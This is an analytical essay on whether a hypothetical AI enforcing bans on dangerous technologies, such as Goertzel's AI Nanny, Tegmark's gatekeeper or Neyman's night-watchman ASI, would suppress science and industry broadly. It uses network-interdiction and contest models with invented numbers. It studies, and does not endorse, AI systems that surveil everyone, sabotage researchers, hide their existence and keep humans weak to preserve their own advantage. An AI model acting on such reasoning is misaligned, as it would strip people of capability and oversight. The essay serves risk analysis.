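# Would an AI that enforces technology bans hold back science and industry in general?

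## Proposals for an AI that enforces bans on technology

Some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed giving an AI the job of stopping people from building or using a few very dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses and AI systems far more capable than their makers. An enforcer is an AI system with both this job and the power to do it, and none exists. Most of the discussion concerns how to stop those few technologies. The effects on the rest of science and industry get less attention, though an enforcer strong enough to stop one kind of research could probably stop much more.

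An AI instructed to prevent engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of a pathogen that somebody has designed or altered in a laboratory, could do so in at least two ways. It could watch every laboratory, check every order for synthetic DNA, and step in when a team starts to assemble something lethal. Or it could make sure that few people can do biology. Suppliers of lab equipment would go out of business, students would choose other subjects, and any remaining research would be slow and expensive. Both approaches would prevent engineered pandemics, but the second would also leave the world with few or no new vaccines, and an instruction that mentions only engineered pandemics gives the AI no reason to avoid that loss.

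Targeted interdiction blocks the particular projects, materials or steps that lead to a banned technology and leaves other work alone, for example by watching laboratories and stopping a lethal project. Broad suppression prevents the banned technology by holding back science, industry or human ability in general, for example by making biologists scarce. If broad suppression lasts long enough across enough fields, it produces stagnation, a lasting halt or severe slowing of technological progress. Even perfectly targeted interdiction can cause stagnation if many other fields need the banned technology, because the ban will slow them all.

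### Why anyone wants an enforcer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the worry behind these proposals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. As a share of population,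 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
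- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

If a weapon is cheap enough, somebody in such a world will use it. Bostrom imagines, for example, a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

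Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, and build effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology as "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and success would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become.

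Bostrom favours narrower restrictions. In biology these include background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biohacking, and a rule that a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. But such measures guard against only some black balls. For general protection Bostrom turns to global governance and policing that relies on surveillance, and argues that together they would make it safe to continue with science and technology in most cases, even if the hypothesis is true.

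Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scenario involves intense surveillance. Everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. Suspicious footage goes to a human officer, who decides whether to ask a question, send a drone or dispatch the police. At about US$140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit.

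An enforcer would both monitor and decide, whereas Bostrom's AI only monitors and leaves the decisions to people. One reason to want an enforcer is speed, since Bostrom allows that a dangerous discovery could be put to use within hours or days. Another is that people find it hard to hold each other to a ban. Calls for restraint on a single technology are common. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. That proposal would slow one line of research, and, as is usual with such proposals, anyone who ignored the delay might gain by it.

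### Three designs and what they leave to science

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed the difficulty of enforcing selective bans in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The futurist Ray Kurzweil had recommended "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up only the dangerous parts of a technology. Goertzel doubted that slow-moving government agencies could enforce such a selective policy as destruction became cheaper and easier, and thought it might take an AI to do it. The AI Nanny was therefore first conceived as a way to enforce something like targeted bans. It was also meant to be temporary. Goertzel's argument has four empirical premises: halting technology is not feasible, small groups can do ever more damage, people are losing the ability to monitor the danger, and a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good "Singularity" (an explosive growth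 of machine intelligence that remakes the world). The fifth premise is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots, as well as connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Goertzel gives it these goals:

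- not to modify its preprogrammed goals (a strong inhibition);
- not to change its own general intelligence rapidly (likewise);
- to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity of useful resources such as food, housing and computers;
- to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
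- not to do things whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand (a strong inhibition);
- to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Some of the Nanny's goals protect science. Ending disease takes a great deal of biology, so a Nanny that closed every laboratory would fail at that task. But the goals do not require that people do the research. A machine with superhuman intelligence and its own robots could do it instead, leaving human scientists without work or without permission to do research.

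The ban on threatening technologies is even looser, because Goertzel does not list the technologies it covers. Strong encryption, independent robot factories and better computers could each make people harder to supervise, and the Nanny would judge for itself which of them threatened its work. The clause could be read to cover only a handful of weapons and rival AIs, or most of advanced industry. The best check on the broad reading is the inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose. It applies to secret measures too, since the test is what people would think if they knew. It would be less effective against gradual restrictions that a frightened public had come to accept.

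The 200-year term also does little to settle how long the bans would last. Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary and suggests that if the hard problems remain unsolved at the end, people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. If they solve the problems after 20 years, they must still wait out the other 180. To the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the system starts, when nobody can undo it, Goertzel's whole reply is "Oops." The abstract of his follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that either delays the Singularity or holds it off "eternally". While the Nanny runs, its goals include staying smarter and more powerful than any human.

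The LessWrong entry *Nanny AI* summarises an objection to the whole scheme from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argue that programming a safe Nanny means solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully "friendly" AI, one whose goals are reliably good for humanity. If they are right, the Nanny gains its builders little time, since they would already know most of what they hoped to learn under its protection. Goertzel finds it implausible that the Nanny is harder to build than a friendly AI, which must keep its goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. The Nanny need not do this. His reply addresses relative difficulty but does not show that anyone can write the Nanny's goals well enough, and he concedes that specifying them precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution.

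The physicist Max Tegmark describes a version with one goal, compared with seven in Goertzel's. The "gatekeeper" in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a superintelligence built to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would use the least intrusive surveillance it could. It might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination, then discourage researchers who persisted, then distract them, and sabotage their work only if all that failed. Tegmark's example of sabotage is nanotechnology that discreetly erases the researchers' memories of their progress. Few people would call that a small interference, so how intrusive the gatekeeper would be depends heavily on what it counts as interference. It would neither help nor hinder work in other fields, such as medicine, and it would not prevent human extinction from other causes.

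Even a gatekeeper that interferes this little could hold back ordinary science. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, states without qualification that technological progress under the gatekeeper is "forever stymied". Tegmark attributes the phrase to possible critics, who give the example of space travel. If spreading life through the cosmos turns out to need superintelligence, the gatekeeper could leave humanity stuck in the solar system for good. In this example, the gatekeeper enforces its single ban as intended and leaves astronautics and engineering schools alone, but progress still stops wherever it requires the banned technology. More precise enforcement would not help, because the problem is what the ban covers.

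Another of Tegmark's scenarios comes closer to broad suppression. The "protector god" is an AI that looks after human happiness while hiding its existence. Tegmark likens it to Goertzel's Nanny, except that it hides. He notes that it may limit human technological progress to keep its own technology far enough ahead to escape detection. Its reason would be concealment rather than an objection to any particular invention.

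In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose job would be to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman imagines a world where the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, the last stretch takes only a year or two, and researchers have more or less learned how to make an AI they can trust. The major powers would agree on the ASI's duties in advance. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might act against its mission, and leave ordinary crime to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed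 and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman expects countries under the night-watchman to go on building "really impressive new technologies", but none of the listed duties requires the system to make this happen. The duties are most explicit about AI research. The night-watchman may block or audit training runs, but it must also keep improving itself so that it can safely permit increasingly advanced AI. In space, it would stop a country from sending out probes to colonise a large part of the universe that the country had claimed too early. The only duty concerning biology is to prevent large-scale bioterrorism, which is nearly the same as the pandemic instruction above. Neyman wants the surveillance for this to be minimally intrusive and guesses that this is "ultimately not that hard", but gives no rule for choosing between more intrusive surveillance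 and less biological research if that guess is wrong.

Two other provisions might help. The night-watchman has a duty to prevent permanent lock-in, such as AI-enforced authoritarianism, and a lasting freeze on science could well count as lock-in. The major powers could also amend its duties or retire it, though Neyman thinks this should be difficult and require a consensus among them. This is a better way to change or end the arrangement than the Nanny offers, at least while the major powers can still agree.

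### Possible, cheapest, chosen

None of these proposals includes broad suppression as a method of enforcement. The fear that an enforcer would resort to it anyway conflates three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

An AI enforcer could suppress science and industry broadly, though it would have to hold back whole fields, in every country, for as long as the ban lasts. Bostrom thinks a worldwide end to invention is hardly realistic, but he is judging the world as it is, with rival states and imperfect police. A machine with the Nanny's robots and surveillance would face fewer obstacles. Such a machine might still have no use for broad suppression, even if it could carry it out.

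Whether broad suppression is cheaper than finding and stopping each dangerous project could depend on the technology. Bostrom's figure of US$140 a head counts against suppression, because an enforcer that can watch everyone for under 1 per cent of world GDP has less need to get rid of biologists. But the figure covers only watching and interpreting what people do. If harmless and lethal work look alike on camera, mistakes and investigations add to the cost, and a missed project could kill millions of people.

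**An enforcer would choose broad suppression.** This depends on the enforcer's goals as well as the effort each method takes. A gatekeeper that really did interfere as little as necessary would avoid broad suppression even where it was the easier method. An AI with only the pandemic instruction would choose it, and might do so even where it was harder if it reduced the remaining risk a little further, since the instruction doesn't include leaving science alone. Goertzel answers a related fear, that the Nanny would turn selfish and make itself a dictator, by pointing out that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. But the AI that emptied the biology departments would still be pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

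## When closing off general capabilities costs less than stopping each project

A prerequisite is any knowledge, material, equipment or skill that a technology requires. Some prerequisites of a weapon have hardly any other use, so blocking them counts as targeted interdiction. Others, such as electricity, machine tools or a degree in chemistry, have thousands of harmless uses, so blocking them is broad suppression. Which method does less harm overall depends on how the prerequisites relate to one another, how many technologies are banned, and how bad it would be if one of them got through.

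### Technologies as a network of prerequisites

One can draw technologies as a network, with an arrow from each prerequisite to whatever requires it. Bostrom suggests a similar refinement to his urn of inventions, in which strings or elastic bands tie some of the balls together, so that pulling out one drags out others.

Several arrows into the same technology can mean that it needs all of those inputs. A uranium bomb needs ore, a means of enriching it, a means of turning the enriched gas into metal, and a workable design. An enforcer can stop the bomb by removing any one of these, so it can choose whichever is least disruptive to remove. But the arrows can also stand for alternatives, and then the enforcer has to block every one. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) considers three ways to enrich uranium: gas centrifuges, gas diffusion and an aerodynamic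 process. If the enforcer banned only centrifuges, a determined builder would use one of the other two.

If the routes to a technology have no prerequisites in common, the cheapest way to block it is to find the cheapest prerequisite on each route and block all of those:

*cost of blocking a technology = sum, over its routes, of the cost of the cheapest prerequisite on each route*

If several routes do share a prerequisite, the enforcer may do better by blocking that prerequisite than by blocking each route separately. Each newly invented route is one more to block, which is a reason to discourage some research early. Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, another way to enrich uranium. Any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier for more countries to get the bomb, and he finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

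### The minimum cut

A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates one part of a network from another. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, traces the idea to a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 and that the Pentagon declassified in 1999. Harris and Ross wanted to know how to cut the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They drew the system as 44 districts joined by 105 links and estimated how much each link could carry. The largest flow they could find through this network was 163,000 tons. They also found a set of links, marked "The bottleneck" on their diagram, with a combined capacity of 163,000 tons. All traffic from one side to the other had to cross those links, so no larger flow was possible. No smaller cut was possible either,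 because its links could not have carried the 163,000 tons that the network was already known to carry.

Harris and Ross also criticised railway specialists for treating the network as a bundle of separate through lines. An air force could cut every one of those lines, and trains could still get through by using connected parts of several lines. An enforcer that stops each project on a list of known ones could make the same mistake, because a builder may be able to combine the surviving parts of several stopped projects.

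A network of technologies can be drawn with general capabilities at one end and banned technologies at the other. Each banned technology has its own last few steps, so the number of steps to block there grows with every technology and every route. At the other end, a few general capabilities feed nearly everything. With a single banned technology, the minimum cut, meaning the set of steps that closes every route at the least cost, will often lie near that technology. As the list of bans gets longer, the cost of blocking the last steps rises, while the cost of closing off the general capabilities may hardly change. At some point the minimum cut can jump to the general capabilities.

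The calculation adds up the cost of breaking links but leaves out whatever else depended on them. Requiring that certain harmless activities survive cannot lower the minimum cost, because it only removes options, and it can make the lowest-cost cut much harder to find. Duan (2026), in *Three-Terminal Reachability-Preserving Minimum Node Cut*, studies the simplest case, in which the cut must separate a target from two protected points while leaving those two points connected to each other. One of Duan's examples is a medical treatment that must block a disease-driving protein without breaking a pathway the body needs.

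Computers can find an ordinary minimum cut quickly even in a large network. Duan proves that the version with protected points is NP-complete, even for networks that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Duan also gives a fast method that always finds a valid cut if one exists, at no more than √n times the lowest possible cost, where n is the number of points. For a network of 10,000 points, that guarantee allows a cut with up to 100 times the minimum cost. These are worst cases, and an enforcer capable of running the world's surveillance would probably get much closer to the best cut in most real networks. The difficulty of computing the best cut is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect broad suppression, and the extra cost of a cut that spares harmless work is a stronger one.

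### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an enforcer has to block 20 technologies, each of which can be reached by five separate routes. Stopping them individually means watching all 100 routes, which takes 100 units of resources at one unit per route. The enforcer could instead close off three general prerequisites that every route needs, at 15 units each, or 45 in total. The numbers are made up, and the units are arbitrary.

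If enforcement is the only cost, broad suppression costs 45, compared with 100 for the watch-points. It costs less only because the list of banned technologies is long. With nine on the list, the two methods would cost the same, and with fewer, the watch-points would cost less.

Now add the benefits that other people lose. Say that the watch-points cost society 20 in delayed or abandoned harmless work, and the three closures cost it 1,000. Let w be the weight that the enforcer gives to these losses. At w = 0 it ignores them, and at w = 1 it counts them as heavily as its own expenses. The totals are:

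- targeted interdiction: 100 + 20w
- broad suppression: 45 + 1,000w

On these figures, an enforcer would choose broad suppression only if w, the weight it gives other people's losses, is below about 0.056. If it gave those losses even a tenth of their full weight, it would choose the watch-points instead.

The picture changes once the enforcer can miss something. Suppose that each watch-point and each closure fails to stop 1 per cent of attempts, that somebody makes one attempt at each, and that the misses are independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, with 100 watch-points. With three closures it is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3 per cent. If a failure costs 10,000, the expected cost of failure is about 6,340 for targeted interdiction and 297 for broad suppression. The totals become:

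- targeted interdiction: 6,440 + 20w
- broad suppression: 342 + 1,000w

Broad suppression is now the better option for an enforcer when w is below about 6.2, so the enforcer could count the lost science and industry at six times their full value and still choose it.

Almost all of this comes from expected losses from failure, which differ by about 6,040, whereas enforcement costs differ by only 55. At w = 1, broad suppression has the lower total cost once a failure costs more than about 1,530. An enforcer told only to minimise the chance of failure would choose a 3 per cent chance over a 63 per cent chance whatever the closures cost, and would then probably add the watch-points as well.

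Frightened people might reason in much the same way as such an AI. Bostrom thinks that if cheap nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The harm from failing to stop a project also varies a great deal between technologies. He compares two weapons that each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but if it were a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years in the world as it is. If an enforcer assumed that missing any banned project would be as harmful as missing the pathogen, it would suppress far more than the other technologies on its list justify.

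### What changes the answer

Some of the example's many assumptions matter much more than others. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the cost of a failure at 10,000.

| Change to the example | Chance of a failure, targeted | Chance of a failure, broad | Broad suppression is cheaper if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3% | 6.2 |
| Closures cost 1,500 instead of 45 | 63% | 3% | 4.7 |
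| Each technology has one chokepoint | 18% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Broad suppression loses benefits of 10,000 | 63% | 3% | 0.61 |
| A second independent check everywhere, at double the cost | 1% | 0.03% | 0.21 |
| One banned technology instead of 20 | 5% | 3% | 0.15 |
| 33 attempts at each closure | 63% | 63% | 0.09 |
| All misses have a single cause | 1% | 1% | 0.056 |

Raising the cost of the closures makes little difference. Even at 1,500, over thirty times the original figure, the cost is well below an expected loss of more than 6,000. At w = 1, the enforcer would switch to watch-points only once the closures cost about 5,160.

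A chokepoint is a prerequisite that every known route to a banned technology needs and that few harmless activities need. If each of the 20 technologies has one, the enforcer can replace 100 watch-points with 20. Targeted interdiction then takes less to run than broad suppression, at 20 against 45. But if each point has a 1 per cent miss rate, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 fails, which is enough to leave broad suppression ahead at w = 1. Whether real technologies have chokepoints is a separate question, and the answer probably differs between uranium and software.

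Better monitoring matters more. Adding a second check at each watch-point, independent of the first and also missing 1 per cent of attempts, lowers the miss rate to one in 10,000. This doubles the cost of enforcement, but an enforcer that gave other people's losses a quarter of their full weight would now choose the watch-points. If the technologies also have chokepoints, the enforcer would prefer targeted interdiction at every value of w, including zero. Even an enforcer with no interest in science would then leave most of it alone, which is the most encouraging result in the example.

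The second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses, and two inspectors who run the same software may well have the same blind spot. But shared blind spots also weaken the case for broad suppression. If all misses had a single cause that occurs 1 per cent of the time, a hundred watch-points would be no more likely to fail than three closures, so the risk of failure would not favour either approach. However, many weapons might then get through at once, which the example counts as one failure.

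Assuming that people make only one attempt at each closure favours broad suppression more than any other assumption. When a prerequisite has thousands of legitimate uses, thousands of people will want it back, and they would smuggle it, make it in secret or bribe whoever guards it. At about 33 attempts per closure, the chance that somebody succeeds is as high as with the watch-points. But most smugglers of, say, laboratory equipment would use it for something harmless, so a leak in a general closure is usually less dangerous than a miss at the last step before a weapon. The original 3 per cent is fair only if the closures discourage nearly everyone from trying, or if the enforcer is so much stronger than the population that resistance hardly matters.

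### Bostrom's easy nukes

Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs is a hard case for both methods. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and people later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending a battery's current through a metal object between two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

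Such a bomb needs the idea and all three materials, so the authorities could prevent it by blocking any one of these. They might begin with the idea. Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish, but he would have to either withhold the reason and persuade few of them, or explain it and spread the secret. Suppose that he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government facilities. The government would face huge legal and political challenges, and could not defend the ban in public without revealing what it was meant to hide. It would have to close every university physics department and force out many staff and students. The banned physicists would have plenty of time to wonder what the danger was. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell colleagues to impress them or publish it in protest. Laboratory employees would reveal things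 by accident, spies would carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently. Bostrom expects the secret to get out sooner or later, "probably sooner".

The remaining option is to ban the materials, and Bostrom thinks a government might find the political will to do so after nuclear explosions in a few cities. He rules out banning metal, because its use is "almost synonymous with civilization". A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would lie around the landscape for a long time. It could seize batteries and magnets, though some people would have hidden theirs. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would go on destroying cities. In the end, people would abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. The government would enforce the bans with informants, police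 raids and digital monitoring, and might summarily execute anyone found with forbidden materials.

Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the ruins. Even then, survivors would remember the idea and could use it once they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

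Closing off general prerequisites in this story is expensive and unreliable. It doesn't reduce surveillance either, because the police must still search homes for glass and batteries, which everybody used to own. Bostrom concludes that restricting materials works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere or the economy needs them in too many places. By his reasoning, society should respond to a technology that is extremely easy to make with more surveillance rather than less industry.

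Some of these obstacles come from the limits of Roosevelt's government more than from the problem itself. An AI enforcer that answered to no court could shut the physics departments overnight, and if it acted worldwide, it could also stop foreign scientists from making the discovery. It would find it harder to deal with the glass on the ground.

### Models of how to delay a project

Real bombs are difficult to make, which leaves room for targeted action. Operations researchers study such problems as network interdiction, and *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) reviews the models and solution methods. The usual model is a game between a leader and a follower. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) gives a typical version, in which the leader has a limited budget to remove or weaken parts of a network,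 and the follower then sends as much as possible through what remains. In another common version, the leader tries to make the follower's shortest route as long as possible. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) lists nuclear smuggling, drug enforcement and border patrols among the applications.

Brown and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary "proliferator", a country that secretly builds its first nuclear weapons. It is a medium-sized developing country with its own uranium ore, nuclear power stations, good universities and a modern chemical industry. It has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wants enough highly enriched uranium for six simple bombs a year, which requires diverting about 68 metric tons of concentrated ore annually. The project would be hard to stop by cutting off the ore, because a month's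 supply would fit on a small truck and international safeguards cover only imports and exports of the material.

The researchers broke the project into about 200 tasks with 600 links between them. A link typically means that one task must finish before another can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, sets the completion date. An "interdictor" first chooses which tasks to delay, for example by embargo or sabotage. The case study allows only mild, non-military measures, each of which delays its task by between four months and five years. The proliferator sees what the interdictor has done and replans to finish as early as possible. It can switch to another enrichment method or spend extra money to speed up some tasks.

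The best tasks to delay are not always on the critical path, although military planners who looked at the problem usually assumed they were. Brown and colleagues give a small example in which a two-week delay to any critical task sets the whole project back by two weeks. Another task has two weeks to spare, so it isn't critical, but the interdictor can delay it by six weeks, which sets the project back by four.

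Without interference, the proliferator finishes in 260 weeks, or five years. One interdiction raises this to 316 weeks, and two raise it to about 350. After that the gains are smaller. With three interdictions, the best plan the algorithm found delayed completion to 352 weeks, and the algorithm could establish only that no plan would delay it beyond about 374. When the proliferator faces two interdictions, an extra $100 million lets it recover about ten weeks.

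Keeping the two interdictions secret made little difference. The proliferator needs 356 weeks if it never notices them and 348 if it sees them and adapts as well as it can. The main reason is a task called cascade loading, roughly the filling of the linked enrichment machines with uranium gas. All three enrichment methods require it, so the proliferator can't avoid it by switching methods, and it appeared in every best plan the algorithm found. A proliferator can avoid the task by buying enriched uranium instead of making it, but two interdictions still delay it by 36 weeks, from 208 to 244.

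These results favour targeted interdiction. A couple of well-chosen delays lengthen a national weapons programme by about a third, without closing any universities. But the proliferator still gets its bomb in under seven years, whereas an enforcer would have to stop it permanently, perhaps with a long series of further interdictions. The costs in the case study are also fictitious.

Brown and colleagues also make the interdictor's task easier by assuming that it will know which enrichment method the proliferator has chosen by the time it needs to act. "One interdiction" can therefore mean a plan with three alternative targets, one for each method, and the interdictor acts against only one. If it could not tell which method was in use, it would have to block all three, as in the worked example. Much of the saving from targeted action comes from good intelligence, which may be much harder to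 get on a secretive group with a small laboratory than on a government with an enrichment plant.

The model could not have produced a plan for broad suppression either, because its list contains only the tasks of one weapons project. But some of those tasks depend on equipment that ordinary industry also uses. The project needs a metallurgical furnace, and one interdiction the researchers describe is an international agreement to hinder purchases of any furnace suitable for weapons work. This would also hurt other buyers of such furnaces, but the objective is only to make the project take as long as possible, so it doesn't include their losses. Brown and colleagues note that limits on a plan's political, environmental or economic impact would be easy to add. The interdictor would then choose the longest delay possible within those limits, much as a person might want an enforcer to do.

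An enforcer could also adjust its plan as a project proceeds. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treats the length of each task in a nuclear project as random, and compares an interdictor that commits to a plan in advance with one that adapts as it learns more. Brown and colleagues point out that if an interdictor holds some effort back and reruns Brown and colleagues' model during the project, it can do at least as well as with the original plan. This favours targeted action against projects that take years. It helps less against a weapon that someone can build in a weekend, because there may be nothing to observe until it is too late.

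More recent work shows why an enforcer might still target inputs that many activities share. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) replaces attacks on single tasks with attacks on groups of tasks that depend on the same supplier, team of specialists or platform, so one attack can slow every task in the group. Wu and colleagues warn that models which treat delays as independent can badly underestimate the worst case, and that one cannot judge a combination of attacks by looking at each separately. The problem is computationally hard in general, but their shortcuts matched an exact solver on networks of 5,000 activities in much less time, so an enforcer could probably find very good targets of this kind.

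Restricting a shared input gives an enforcer with a fixed budget more delay per intervention than restricting a specialised one, but it also does more damage to everyone else. Wu and colleagues give two real examples, neither caused by an attack. Shortages of fasteners and other shared parts held up many stages of the Boeing 787's assembly at once and contributed to years of delay. In the chip shortage of 2020–2023, manufacturers kept working at a reduced pace while they waited months longer for components. An enforcer that restricted chips to slow a few weapons projects would slow all those manufacturers in the same way.

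## Why a weaker population is easier to police

A long list of banned technologies gives an enforcer one reason to prefer broad suppression. It may have another reason even if only one technology is banned, because its success depends on the capability gap, which is its advantage in ability and resources over the people it polices. An enforcer can widen this gap by becoming stronger or by keeping everyone else weak. Better computers, cheaper machine tools and wider scientific training all help people hide a forbidden project, finish it before anyone notices, or defend it.

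### A simple contest

Economists model lawsuits, lobbying and wars with formulas in which each side's chance of winning depends on the strength it brings. A simple one gives the chance p that an enforcer stops an attempt at a banned technology:

*p = E² / (E² + H²)*

E is the enforcer's strength and H is the strength of the people it polices. "Strength" combines intelligence, equipment, money and information. Squaring E and H is an assumption, and it gives a lead more weight than simple proportion would.

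With E at 10 and H at 1, p is 0.990. If people become twice as strong, p falls to 0.962, so the share of attempts that succeed rises from 1.0 to 3.8 per cent. This increase matters a great deal if a single success would be a catastrophe and people keep trying.

| Enforcer's strength (E) | People's strength (H) | Chance of stopping one attempt | Chance of stopping 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 99.0% | 37% |
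| 10 | 2 | 96.2% | 2% |
| 20 | 2 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 100 | 2 | 99.96% | 96% |

Only the ratio of E to H affects the result. The enforcer can therefore offset a doubling of H by doubling its own strength, or it can hold H at 1. If it cared only about p, it would do whichever took less effort.

An enforcer that is already ahead gains more from weakening people by one unit than from strengthening itself by one unit. When E is 10 and H is 1, lowering H by 0.1 reduces the chance of failure as much as raising E by about 1.1. But the benefit of weakening people shrinks as the enforcer's lead grows. A rise in H from 1 to 2 adds 2.9 percentage points to the chance of failure when E is 10, but only about three in a million when E is 1,000. An enforcer that far ahead would hold people back only if it gave their losses almost no weight.

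The enforcer's lead can also shrink. If H grows by 2 per cent a year and E stays at 10, H equals E after about 116 years. After 200 years, the term of Goertzel's AI Nanny, the enforcer stops only 3.5 per cent of attempts.

H measures what people could use against the enforcer, not their general prosperity. A better arthritis treatment adds almost nothing to H, while a cheap automated laboratory adds a lot. Under this formula, an enforcer therefore has a reason to restrict general-purpose abilities in particular, which also have the largest number of harmless uses.

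### The Nanny's nearly fixed intelligence

Goertzel accepts that the Nanny's inhibition against rapid changes to its own intelligence will keep it from becoming dramatically smarter while it is in charge. He also expects H to rise as destruction gets cheaper and easier. The inhibition would not stop the Nanny from building more robots and sensors in response, but these would help less against people or machines that could outthink it.

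Goertzel explains how the Nanny could recognise a new technology smarter than itself by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. This kind of supervision works only while people remain far less intelligent than the Nanny. Goertzel hopes that technology will fundamentally enhance the human mind, but any such enhancement would make people harder to supervise. Because the Nanny's own intelligence is almost fixed, it has a strong reason to interpret its ban on threatening technologies as a limit on H.

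The goal of ending scarcity conflicts with keeping people weak, because it covers computers, which are among the most useful things that anyone trying to evade the Nanny could own. But the Nanny could end scarcity and still keep control by handing out computers that run only approved software. The goal of ending disease wouldn't protect people's abilities any better, since robots could do the research. People would then be healthy and comfortable, but unable to build anything that the Nanny had not approved.

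The Nanny is inhibited from doing what a strong majority would oppose, but this protects people less against a ceiling on H than against sudden cuts to it. A limit on laboratory automation might directly affect only a few thousand researchers, and it is hard to rally a majority behind inventions that nobody has made yet. The Nanny therefore seems more likely to stop people from becoming stronger than to reduce their strength below its starting level.

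A ceiling would still defeat much of Goertzel's purpose. He wants people to spend the 200 years on research and development, learning how to launch a good Singularity. But anyone who learns how to build a mind that improves itself safely also learns much of how to build one that could overpower the Nanny. This research could therefore raise H more than any other.

### The price of a growing enforcer

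*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes raising E instead. The night-watchman would stay ahead of other AI by improving itself or building more powerful versions. It could earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. Under the contest formula, a night-watchman that doubles its strength whenever people double theirs never needs to slow them down.

The enforcer must then keep getting stronger for as long as people do. If people's strength grows by 2 per cent a year, the enforcer would have to become about 52 times as strong over 200 years to keep its lead. If strength depended only on resources, a ten-to-one lead would require owning 91 per cent of them. A more intelligent enforcer could need a much smaller share, but each improvement in its intelligence could also change its goals. Goertzel limits the Nanny to avoid this problem, whereas Neyman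 assumes that researchers have mostly solved it.

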